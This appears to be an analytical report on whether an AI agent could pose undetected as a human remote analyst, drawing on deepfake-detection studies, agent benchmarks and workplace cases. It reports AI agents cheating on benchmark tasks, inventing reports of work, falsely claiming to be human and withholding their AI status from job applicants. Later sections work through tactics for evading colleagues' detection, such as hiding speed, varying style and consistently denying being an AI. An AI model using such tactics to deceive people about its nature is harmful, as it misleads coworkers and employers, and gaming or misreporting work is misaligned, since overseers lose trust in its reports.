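Researchers have mostly tested whether listeners can recognise synthetic voices in short recordings. For *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023), Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people. Listeners spotted 73% of the synthetic clips, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly.

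Later clones were harder to spot. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington and two co-authors found that listeners recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone and the real person, they thought both clips came from the same speaker about 80% of the time.

The 80% figure matters most for fraud by video call, where a criminal imitates a manager the victim knows. A team has never heard a newly hired analyst's voice before, so the agent only has to sound like a real person and keep the same voice from week to week.

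The figure is similar for whole conversations. *Human or Machine?*, the spoken Turing test whose human baselines appeared earlier, created 144 dialogues with speech synthesisers, leaving gaps of about 0.2 seconds between turns and adding background noise from real recordings. Judges recognised these dialogues as artificial 64% of the time.

All these experiments used recordings. A synthesiser working from a finished script has each whole sentence before it starts to speak, so it can put the stress in the right place. On a call, the system may have to start speaking a sentence before the language model has finished writing it.

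### A Turing test for nine voice systems

*Human or Machine?* mainly tested systems that respond to speech with speech. Twenty-eight people from ten countries and regions talked with nine systems in a recording studio, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Chinese models. Conversations usually lasted 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers told some systems to play a role, such as the speaker's mother discussing an exam grade or a friend back from a holiday in Europe.

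Other people then played an online game in which they listened to the recordings and decided whether the second speaker was human. By September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgments. Correct answers earned them points and a place on a public leaderboard.

No system came close to passing. The pass rates ran from 7% to 31%, far below the human baselines of 87% and 70%.

The researchers had edited the recordings in ways that helped the AI systems. They evened out the pauses, so slow replies no longer revealed a system. They discarded conversations in which a system said it was an AI. They also left out many of the human conversations with interruptions, because most of the systems couldn't interrupt naturally and listeners would have noticed the difference. Listeners on a live call would have all of these clues.

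The synthesised dialogues passed more often than most of the nine systems did, so poor sound quality can't fully explain the systems' low scores. Their behaviour in conversation must have mattered too.

To find out what was wrong, the researchers had people rate the dialogues on 18 qualities. The systems did almost as well as humans on logic, pronunciation and remembering what the other speaker had said. They did badly at sounding spontaneous. Their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words or none, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. They were also too agreeable. A typical reply called a speaker's five-day trip to Korea "absolutely amazing".

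A persona prompt can stop a system from gushing, just as it changed the writing style of the text models. It probably has less effect on breathing and rhythm if the speech generator never learned to produce them.

Listeners who said they were most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Self-reported knowledge had made no difference in Jones and Bergen's text games. If the effect in speech is real, a talking agent would be less likely to pass as human at a software company than in most other offices.

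These results cover systems from 2025, and companies have released newer ones since. The players also couldn't ask questions themselves, so the test doesn't measure how well listeners would do in their own conversations.

A detector trained for this task did much better than people, but general-purpose models did worse. Human listeners were right 73% of the time. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time, and one version of GPT-4o recognised only one of the 144 synthesised dialogues. The researchers then trained the detector to rate the 18 qualities and combine the ratings into a verdict. It was right 96% of the time and recognised 93% of the synthesised dialogues, although its training had included none.

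An employer might want to run such a detector on recorded meetings. It performed well on recordings from other collections, including noisy telephone calls, but it misclassified four of 128 human conversations, or about 3%, as machine ones. At that rate, if a company scanned one call from each of 1,000 remote employees, one of whom was an AI, the detector would flag about 31 real people. Even if it also caught the AI, about 31 of its 32 flags would be wrong.

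### The Griffin trial

On 1 October 2026, Tavus announced a full-duplex model called Griffin and claimed the model was the first to pass a Turing test over live video. The company's chief executive, Hassaan Raza, had spoken of "AI coworkers" in a 2025 interview with SiliconANGLE.

Griffin replaces the chain with two parts. According to Business Today's *Beyond chatbots*, the first follows the caller continuously and determines when to speak, interrupt or murmur "mm-hm", and the second generates the voice and picture together. The second part draws the whole scene, including the fingers, shadows and background, from a single reference image. Mediasat reports that the preview version, Griffin-Lite, produces video in 320-millisecond pieces and can copy a voice from a ten-second recording.

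Tavus ran the trial itself. It recruited the participants through an outside research platform, according to Protos' *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears* (2026). ASCII.jp (2026) adds that they came from the United States and Europe, and that Tavus told them the other party was another participant. Mint's *Can you tell if your interviewer is AI?*, which relies on a New York Post report, calls the conversation a simulated job interview. Both descriptions could be true if the participants thought one participant was interviewing another.

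As mentioned earlier, 26 of the 54 participants took the avatar for a person after one minute. That is 48%, and the usual formula gives this interval:

0.481 ± 1.96 × √(0.481 × 0.519 / 54) = 0.481 ± 0.133

The true pass rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 61%. The result is close to 50%, but 50% is the chance level only in a three-party test, such as the one UC San Diego publicised, in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games.

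Mediasat, ASCII.jp, Protos and Mint all give the figure for Griffin, but none gives a human baseline, and the interpretation of the result could depend on it. If 43 of 54 participants (80%) had judged a real caller to be human, Griffin would be 31 points behind, far outside the margin of error of about 17 points. If only 35 of 54 (65%) had done so, the gap would be 17 points and the margin about 18, so the difference between Griffin and a person could be due to chance.

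Tavus could also have easily collected a human baseline. It had told people that they would meet another participant, and pairing them with each other for 27 one-minute calls would have produced 54 verdicts on humans.

The comparison with the company's older system is much stronger evidence. Only one of 41 people took that system for human, under conditions that Mediasat describes as similar, and Tavus's claim that earlier systems scored below 3% rests on this result. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 13%, well below the interval for Griffin. The older system also serves as a weak control, as ELIZA did in the text games. Nearly all the participants recognized that it wasn't human, so they weren't calling everybody human just because Tavus had told them to expect a human. Griffin is therefore clearly a big improvement over the older system, whatever the missing baseline would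 have shown.

Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Mint reports that average confidence was 79% among those who thought the avatar was human and 81% among those who recognised that it was not. A colleague's certainty that she met a real person on a call would therefore be weak evidence that she did.

Being asked seems to have changed some participants' minds. More than half of them (at least 28) said they had never suspected an AI, but only 26 answered "human", so at least two must have decided that the avatar was a machine when Tavus asked. Nobody asks in an ordinary meeting, so the share of people who leave without suspicion could be higher than 48%.

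People who became suspicious of the avatar usually did so within 20 seconds, according to Mediasat. This suggests that the face, the voice or the first exchange gave the avatar away, rather than a clever question.

Critics responded within a day. Protos reported that users of the social network X had attached a note to the announcement, calling the results "not independently verified" and saying that they followed no standard protocol. Protos also pointed out that Tavus had not published the participants' demographics. This matters because people who use video avatars at work might recognise one faster than people who have never seen one. NDTV's *अब आपकी जगह AI देगा नौकरी का इंटरव्यू!* (2026), an Indian report on the launch, noted that outside experts had not yet tested the model. Only selected testers had access to it, so most researchers could not have repeated the trial.

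### What the VideoFDB score measures

Tavus also cites a first place on VideoFDB, the Nvidia benchmark. The scores run from 0 to 5.

| Part of the benchmark | Real people | Griffin-Lite | Next best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.44 |
| Generation | 3.92 | 3.83 | 2.80 |

Perception covers how well a system responds to what the caller does, such as pausing or laughing, while generation covers the system's own behaviour on screen. Griffin-Lite closed 92% of the gap between the next best system and people in generation, but only 38% in perception. Tavus advertises that Griffin is "37% ahead" of its nearest rival at reacting in the moment, which matches the scores of 3.83 and 2.80.

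The benchmark consists of 237 clips from real video calls between two people. The system being tested takes the place of one of them and receives the other person's audio and video in real time, along with written background on the conversation. A language model then grades the system's response against written criteria.

For generation, the criteria are whether the conversation flows, whether the system's mood fits the caller's, and whether its nods, smiles and interjections are appropriate and well timed. None covers whether the face looks real. The judge also works largely from timed transcripts and written captions of the sound and picture, so if a caption says that the avatar smiled and nodded, the judge has little chance of noticing that its skin looked waxy.

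The caller in each clip is also a recording. She doesn't react if the avatar interrupts her, so the benchmark can't show whether the avatar would recover from such a mistake in a live call.

A near-human score is also easy to overrate because the judge gives real people an average of only 3.92 for generation. As with the bots that beat the human baseline in the BotPrize, a system could reach that average by nodding and smiling more correctly than people do while looking much less like them in other respects.

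Nvidia's role makes the score more independent than the 48%, but perhaps not fully independent. Mazumdar and colleagues describe a procedure in which a developer runs its own model on the clips and sends the output to Nvidia for marking. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if Nvidia also ran the model.

### From one minute to a weekly meeting

The Griffin trial applies most directly to an analyst's first call with one colleague who has no reason to be suspicious. A team meeting is harder because anyone present might notice something. If each of five colleagues independently had a 48% chance of taking the avatar for human, the chance that all five would do so would be less than 3%. Real colleagues don't judge independently, and most of them would be looking at a chart or reading their email. But one who did notice could message the others during the meeting.

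A longer call also gives people more time to test who they are talking to. Griffin can handle some of the requests they might make, at least in the company's own demonstrations. Mint describes one in which the avatar talks somebody through a Rubik's Cube and another in which it plays Simon Says, which involves following instructions to move. Asking it to wave or touch its nose may therefore not expose it. The demonstrations don't show how often Griffin fails, though.

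The agent would also have to keep its face, voice and room consistent from week to week. A single reference image makes the face easy to reproduce, but a real room changes. It gets dark earlier in November, and the mug on the desk moves. An agent working as an analyst could avoid some of this by blurring the background, as many people do, or by turning the camera off on most calls and blaming the connection.

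Her colleagues will also ask about the work. On a call about the quarterly forecast, the agent has to find the right figure in a spreadsheet and explain it while keeping its face and voice in step with the conversation. Good timing will not make up for a wrong figure. The one-minute calls in the Griffin trial involved no work of this kind.

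## Keeping up the work for weeks, 2024 to 2026

Once the analyst has got through her first video call, her colleagues start to depend on her. The manager expects the forecast on the day she promised it. A colleague whose invoice she offered to check expects an answer without reminding her. They want her to ask about unclear requests, ideally before she has spent two days on the wrong version, and not to ask again about something they explained last week. What she tells them about herself in June also has to be consistent with what she told them in March.

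Human analysts also miss deadlines and forget promises, but an agent has to get through thousands of small exchanges a year without revealing that it is an AI.

### The odds of staying undetected

Suppose that in every interaction a colleague has the same probability p of realising the analyst is a machine, regardless of what happened in earlier interactions. The probability that the analyst remains undetected after n interactions is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

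If each interaction carries a 2% risk of exposure, about 2% of agents remain undetected after 200 interactions. If the risk is 0.5%, about 37% do. An even chance of remaining undetected requires a risk of about 0.35%, or one exposure in roughly 290 interactions. At 20 messages a day, an agent reaches 200 interactions in two working weeks and 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. An even chance of lasting the year requires a risk of about 0.014%, or one in 7,200.

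Short tests can hardly tell these agents apart. The median conversation in the fifteen-minute text games had 22 messages. An agent with a 0.35% risk of detection per message would get through 22 messages undetected 93% of the time, compared with 99.7% for an agent with a 0.014% risk. Over a year, colleagues would almost certainly detect the first agent and would have an even chance of detecting the second.

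The independence assumption is unrealistic, though, partly because colleagues come to trust each other. If the risk of detection is 2% in each of the first 20 interactions and 0.1% in each one after that, about 56% of agents remain undetected after 200 interactions.

Shared suspicion has the opposite effect. Suppose each interaction has a 2% chance of producing an odd moment, and anyone who knows of three odd moments works out the truth. Five colleagues each have 40 interactions with the analyst. If they never compare notes, she has about a 79% chance of fooling all five. If they tell each other about every odd moment, her chance falls to about 24%. It would fall further if they started testing her after the first odd moment.

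### Freelance projects

To keep the job, the agent also has to produce work that her manager will accept. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis, most of them from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

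The AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Across the agents tested, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes.

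Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* put Fable 5 at 16.1%.

Better models probably account for only part of the rise, because the center also improved the software around them. The newer agents could use more than 30 professional applications and had up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The center added this step because agents tended to overrate their own work.

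The center capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project. If every attempt had reached the cap, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average professional charged. Most attempts probably cost less, since the center set the cap high enough for most projects to finish below it. But a client would still have to pay somebody to find the one deliverable in six that was good enough.

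That checking can be difficult. When GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, it produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have been satisfied with work that would have disappointed a colleague who opened the model a week later to move the sink. An automated judge that the center built was much too lenient with newer models, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.25%.

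The index leaves out projects that require teamwork or interaction with the client, so an agent could score 100% without ever having a question answered or the brief changed halfway through.

### Blind comparison of finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more favourable picture of AI than the Remote Labor Index, which launched the same month. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built its tasks from the work of 44 occupations. Experts compared finished work without knowing whether it came from a person or a model, and the best models were approaching the quality of the professionals' work.

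Mazeika and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of work. In their view, GDPval covers tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, many of them in design, audio or video. A financial analyst's written reports are more like the GDPval tasks, so the low scores for animation may understate what an agent could do in her job.

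*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes a GDPval task in which an accountant prepares a profit and loss report for a music tour. The AI succeeds if the judge prefers its report to the expert's or calls a tie. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. This is a weakness, because the automated judge on the Remote Labor Index badly overestimated the newest models.

GDPval hides who did the work, but it is not a Turing test, because an expert can prefer a report while being certain that a machine wrote it. The expert also never asks the author why the hotel costs are so high, or comes back a month later with corrected ticket sales. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take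 over a whole profession.

### Simulated colleagues and real software

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) adds simulated colleagues. The agent works at an imaginary software firm on 175 tasks in areas such as engineering, project management and financial analysis. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the firm has its own chat system, shared files, code store and project planner, and language models play the other employees. To finish a task, the agent may have to find out who has a piece of information and ask for it. A script awards partial credit for each stage the agent completes.

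The researchers concluded in 2024 that agents were not close to automating all of these tasks, although the tasks were well-defined office and coding work. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) points out that the benchmark covers finance only briefly, so it's a limited guide to the analyst's job.

The simulated colleagues are also easier to work with than real ones. They have no deadlines of their own, and they don't complain to each other when a new analyst keeps asking the same question. A message that no person would write can still earn full credit if it gets the agent the right file.

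*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has agents carry out long professional tasks on a desktop, often across several applications. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), there are 108 tasks, and the median time a person needs is about 1.6 hours. Agents lose track of constraints or of information they found earlier, miss changes that the screen doesn't show, and fail to check their results. An agent that loses track of a constraint might, for example, report in dollars after the manager asked for euros.

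The benchmark reports both complete success and partial credit, and the two can differ widely. If a task requires ten results and an agent gets each right 95% of the time, it earns 95% partial credit on average but completes the whole task only 60% of the time. The analyst's manager would care about the complete success rate, because a budget with one wrong total still needs correcting before anyone can use it.

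In some of the tasks, the agent needs information or permission from a simulated user. This tests whether the agent can ask a necessary question, but not whether it picks a good moment to interrupt, because the simulated user always answers. In the experiments for *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, served as the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. The simulated user may therefore have interpreted the agent's questions more easily than a busy finance director would.

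### Succeeding half the time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. The researchers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run an agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The time horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

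OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out in 2025. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted in *tdko's shortform* (2025). A curve through those two points follows this formula, where t is the task length in minutes:

odds of success = (137 / t)^0.815

At 25 minutes the odds of success are 4 to 1, or 80%. Extrapolating the curve gives very roughly 9 minutes for a 90% success rate and 30 seconds for 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

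The difference matters in a job with many tasks. If the analyst has 20 tasks a month and an 80% chance of completing each one, she will fail four on average and has about a 1% chance of completing all 20. With a 99% chance on each task, she would have an 82% chance of completing all 20.

However, an agent's failures may be concentrated in certain tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager might therefore learn which tasks to give the agent, as managers do with human staff, and it would then fail less often than its 50% horizon suggests.

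METR published new estimates in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures come from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology news site The Information. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and the curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, the 80% horizon would be about 7 hours and the 99% horizon about 9 minutes. A flatter curve would make both shorter.

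The new report includes longer and more open-ended tasks than before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks require judgment, and neither has an answer a program can easily check. The analyst also needs judgment to decide which of twelve cost overruns to bring to her manager.

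METR has warned against reading too much into its figures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's earlier set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it had also estimated human times, rather than measuring them, for more of the long tasks than the short ones.

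Cheating can make the figures even less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An employer would prefer the strictest count, since an analyst who overwrites a formula to make the totals match hasn't reconciled the accounts.

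Even an accurate time horizon would leave out most of what happens between colleagues. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's statement that none of the tasks in the original study involved interacting with other agents. METR also compares its tasks to work that a new recruit or freelancer could do without background knowledge. That comparison is fair for the analyst's first week, but by her third month the team will expect her to know background such as why last year's travel budget was wrong.

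Success rates are lower on real work, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

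In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on real work, and that the gap is growing at the 80% success level. The OpenAI figures support the first part of his argument, since a model with a 50% horizon of a week should complete far more than 46% of three-hour tasks. But they are one company's estimates, and researchers may give agents different kinds of tasks from those in METR's set. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so an agent that failed at half of the analyst's work in October might fail at much less of it a year later.

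### Remembering what she said

An agent that can complete each task may still forget that it promised to do one. A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself, so the software around it has to save notes and add the relevant ones to the model's context, the text it reads before each reply. The agent may never save a detail, fail to find it later, or find an old version and miss the correction.

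An agent also needs a trigger to keep its promises. If the analyst says on Monday that she will send the figures on Thursday, a program that acts only when someone writes to it will not send them unprompted. The software has to record the promise, wake the agent at the right time, and change the date if the manager postpones the meeting.

An invented life creates more of these problems. Suppose a persona prompt gives the analyst a name, a home city and a degree, but no family. In March a colleague asks whether she has any siblings, and she invents a brother in Leeds. Unless the agent saves that detail, it may tell someone else in June that she is an only child. If the agent saves 95% of the details it invents, and colleagues later ask about 20 of them, the chance that it saved all 20 is about 36%.

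The persona prompts in the text games had to work for at most fifteen minutes, so this problem never arose. But agents can be inconsistent even within a single project. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies in 15% of the freelance deliverables, such as a house that looked different from one 3D picture to the next.

*OSWorld 2.0* contrasts its long tasks with those in another benchmark, MyPCBench, where the agent works on a computer set up as a particular person's. The analyst's job combines both demands, since she does long tasks among months of her own files. She might open an old spreadsheet to update it and find a note to herself about why she left out the Danish office. A human analyst would probably remember the reason, or at least writing the note.

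Saving everything solves only part of the problem. An agent that can search every message it has ever received may quote a colleague's casual remark from four months ago word for word, or repeat to one person what another told it in confidence. To seem human, the agent should reliably remember its promises and what it has said about its brother, but be vague about minor details, such as what someone had for lunch months earlier.

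Ng's several-day test would probably catch few of these lapses, but the three-month version of Mann's contract would give colleagues time to notice them. Neither man proposed checking the candidate's personal history, though an inconsistency there could end a secret placement even if the work was excellent.

### Working too well

An agent can also reveal that it isn't human by doing more than a person could. The Center for AI Safety found that current models finished some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some work that a skilled professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful at projects that took people longer. An AI analyst might build a complicated pricing model in a morning and then fail at a task an intern finds easy. Colleagues would find that combination harder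 to explain than speed or carelessness alone.

Hiding its speed would waste most of what the agent can do. Suppose it works five times as fast as a human analyst and can run all 168 hours of the week, while the analyst works 40. It could produce 21 times as much (5 × 168/40). To look human, it would have to deliver about a twentieth of that, and even less if it also imitated holidays and sick leave.

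The employer would unknowingly bear this loss. Whoever operates the agent could use the spare capacity to hold 20 more jobs at other companies, but each job would mean deceiving another team. If each analyst had an even chance of lasting the year, colleagues would catch ten or eleven of the 21. Discovering the first might also lead to the discovery of others if all the analysts wrote the same way.

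Delaying its replies does the agent little harm in ordinary chat but much more in an emergency. Suppose someone finds an error at four o'clock in a board report due at five. The agent could fix it in two minutes, but a person would need three hours. The agent must either miss the deadline or send a correction that no human could have finished in time.

Round-the-clock availability is easy to hide, since the agent can stop replying in the evening. A uniform style takes more effort to hide. People write differently to an intern than to a finance director, and their messages get shorter and sloppier late on a Friday. If all of an agent's messages have the same length, structure and polish, they could attract attention even if each one looks normal on its own. Varying the tone of its chat messages would not harm the employer, unlike the deliberate mistakes that Turing suggested.

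How much output the agent gives up by hiding also depends on how fast the human analysts work. If they start using AI tools and finish their reports five times as fast, the agent no longer needs to hide its speed, only its long hours. It could then deliver about a quarter of its full output without standing out, up from a twentieth.

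## Undisclosed AI in real workplaces and the duty to disclose it, 2024 to 2026

Criminals have already used synthetic faces and voices to deceive employees, though people ran those frauds. A few companies have given AI agents staff roles, and most of the people who worked with these agents knew they were machines. A secret AI analyst would combine features of both cases by doing a job without its colleagues knowing it was a machine.

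### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a phishing message. He then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. According to the South China Morning Post, the city's police had never before come across a bogus video conference in such a scheme. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported that Arup later confirmed the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

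People controlled the fraud throughout. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) quotes police describing someone who posed as senior officers of the company and asked for money. Baron Chan, the police superintendent who briefed reporters, believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add the voices. If he was right, the people shown on the call could not have answered questions, but they may not have needed to, because an employee taking instructions from a chief financial officer mostly listens.

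The fraudsters also relied on trust that the real executives had earned over years. Impersonating real people made the fraud easy to start but also easy to expose, and the employee discovered it when he checked with head office. Nobody could expose the AI analyst this way, because there is no real analyst to call. However, she would have to earn her colleagues' trust, answer their questions and produce forecasts. The Arup case shows that a synthetic face can persuade an employee to obey instructions, but it is not evidence that an agent could hold a job.

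### Job applicants with false faces

In June 2022, the FBI warned employers that people were applying for remote jobs using stolen personal information and deepfakes that disguised their faces or voices. Some had given themselves away in video interviews because their lips didn't match their speech or the interviewer heard a cough or sneeze that didn't show on the face.

In 2024, KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise cyberattacks, hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity and a stock photograph altered with AI. He passed a background check and four video interviews, in which he appeared to match the photograph. The company's security team caught him when his new laptop started loading malware.

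Others lasted much longer. In July 2025, an American court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the companies' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme ran for about three years and brought in over $17 million. These workers were human, but an AI analyst would also need an accomplice to receive the laptop and supply an identity, and the case shows that an accomplice can do this.

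In a threat report from August 2025, Anthropic described North Korean operators who relied on its model Claude to pass technical interviews and then do the work. Some of them apparently could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. This fraud is the closest of all to the secret analyst, because the model supplied much of the skill that the employers were paying for. Anthropic based its account on how the operators used Claude, so it is weaker evidence of whether the employers were happy with the work. A person still chose what to ask the model and what to send, and could notice when an answer contradicted something the team already knew. The work would have stopped without that person.

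### A start-up staffed by agents

In June 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI, a company in which he was the only human. He described the experience in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*. His two co-founders and three employees were AI agents that could send emails, chat on Slack, make phone calls and appear on video. Ratliff created the agents and could give them instructions, but they largely ran the company day to day.

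The agents behaved in ways that few employers would accept from a human. They would phone Ratliff unprompted to report on work they had never done. He estimated that they invented about 10% of what they told him, and he got used to working out which parts were false. Futurism reports that they also made small talk about their weekends, and that the idea of a company offsite set off planning that they couldn't stop.

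Ratliff then hired a human intern, Julia, and had one of the agents supervise her. A video avatar interviewed the candidates, all of whom knew in advance that the staff were AI. The agents often forgot what they had asked Julia to do, so they couldn't check whether she had done it. Ratliff said Julia knew at once that she was talking to machines and that the agents "give themselves away very quickly". Since she had known beforehand, her experience can't show how long an unsuspecting intern would have taken to notice.

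The agents came closest to passing as human on LinkedIn. The site doesn't allow automated accounts and soon banned most of them. Kyle, the chief executive, escaped notice for longer and posted about start-up life in the style of the site's influencers. He gained more than 300 connections, and Ratliff thinks most, but not all, of them knew he was an AI. Kyle wrote in one post that hiring was easy and in another that it was hard, but many human influencers are at least as inconsistent. LinkedIn's marketing department invited Kyle and Ratliff to speak to more than 500 employees by video, and the company banned Kyle the next day.

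A LinkedIn connection rarely needs anything from the person who wrote the post, but Julia needed consistent instructions from day to day, and the agents failed to provide them.

### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* experiment (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

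The customers knew that Claudius was an AI, and they immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and started a craze for tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. When an employee pointed out that 99% of its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

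On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody by that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It later claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' cartoon address, to sign its contract. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

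Staff replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry parcels. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After passing on this explanation, it stopped claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

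Claudius's instructions had told it that it was "a digital agent", so it was not following a persona prompt. Its claims gave it away because other people could check them. Even if customers had believed it was a remote employee, Andon Labs would have known that no Sarah worked there, and customers would have seen that no man in a blazer arrived. The AI analyst would constantly risk similar mistakes, because she would have to talk about a human life all year without promising to visit the office.

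Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models and better software had improved the shop's results. Weeks with a loss became rare. The agent, Claudius, could now look up what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. But staff could still fool it. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for its new AI manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. It also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

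Over the months, Anthropic's staff stopped testing the agent, partly because an AI shopkeeper had come to seem normal. This suggests that early reactions to an AI colleague may not reliably predict how people treat it later.

### Luna and its human employees

In 2026, Andon Labs put another Claude-based agent, Luna, in charge of Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that opened in April and had human staff. Luna had a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. It advertised the jobs and interviewed applicants itself.

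News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna held about 20 interviews over Google Meet, each lasting 5 to 15 minutes, with its camera off. Ryan's *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* reports that Luna told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said it left this out of the job advertisement because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones.

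One applicant remarked that Luna's camera was off, and Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report from bzh.life based on Bloomberg's coverage, adds that the applicant had addressed Luna as "ma'am". This suggests the applicant thought Luna was, or at least might be, a woman.

These interviews came closer than the other cases to an AI agent working undisclosed. They would have been a useful test if someone had asked every applicant afterwards whether they had noticed that Luna was an AI. Luna talked most of the time and, by its makers' account, was terrible at being concise. This may have made some applicants suspicious.

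An undisclosed AI analyst that answered as Luna did in the exchange about the camera would be exposed the first time a colleague asked if it was a machine. Judges in the text games sometimes asked this outright, so anyone secretly placing an agent would need a model that consistently denied being an AI.

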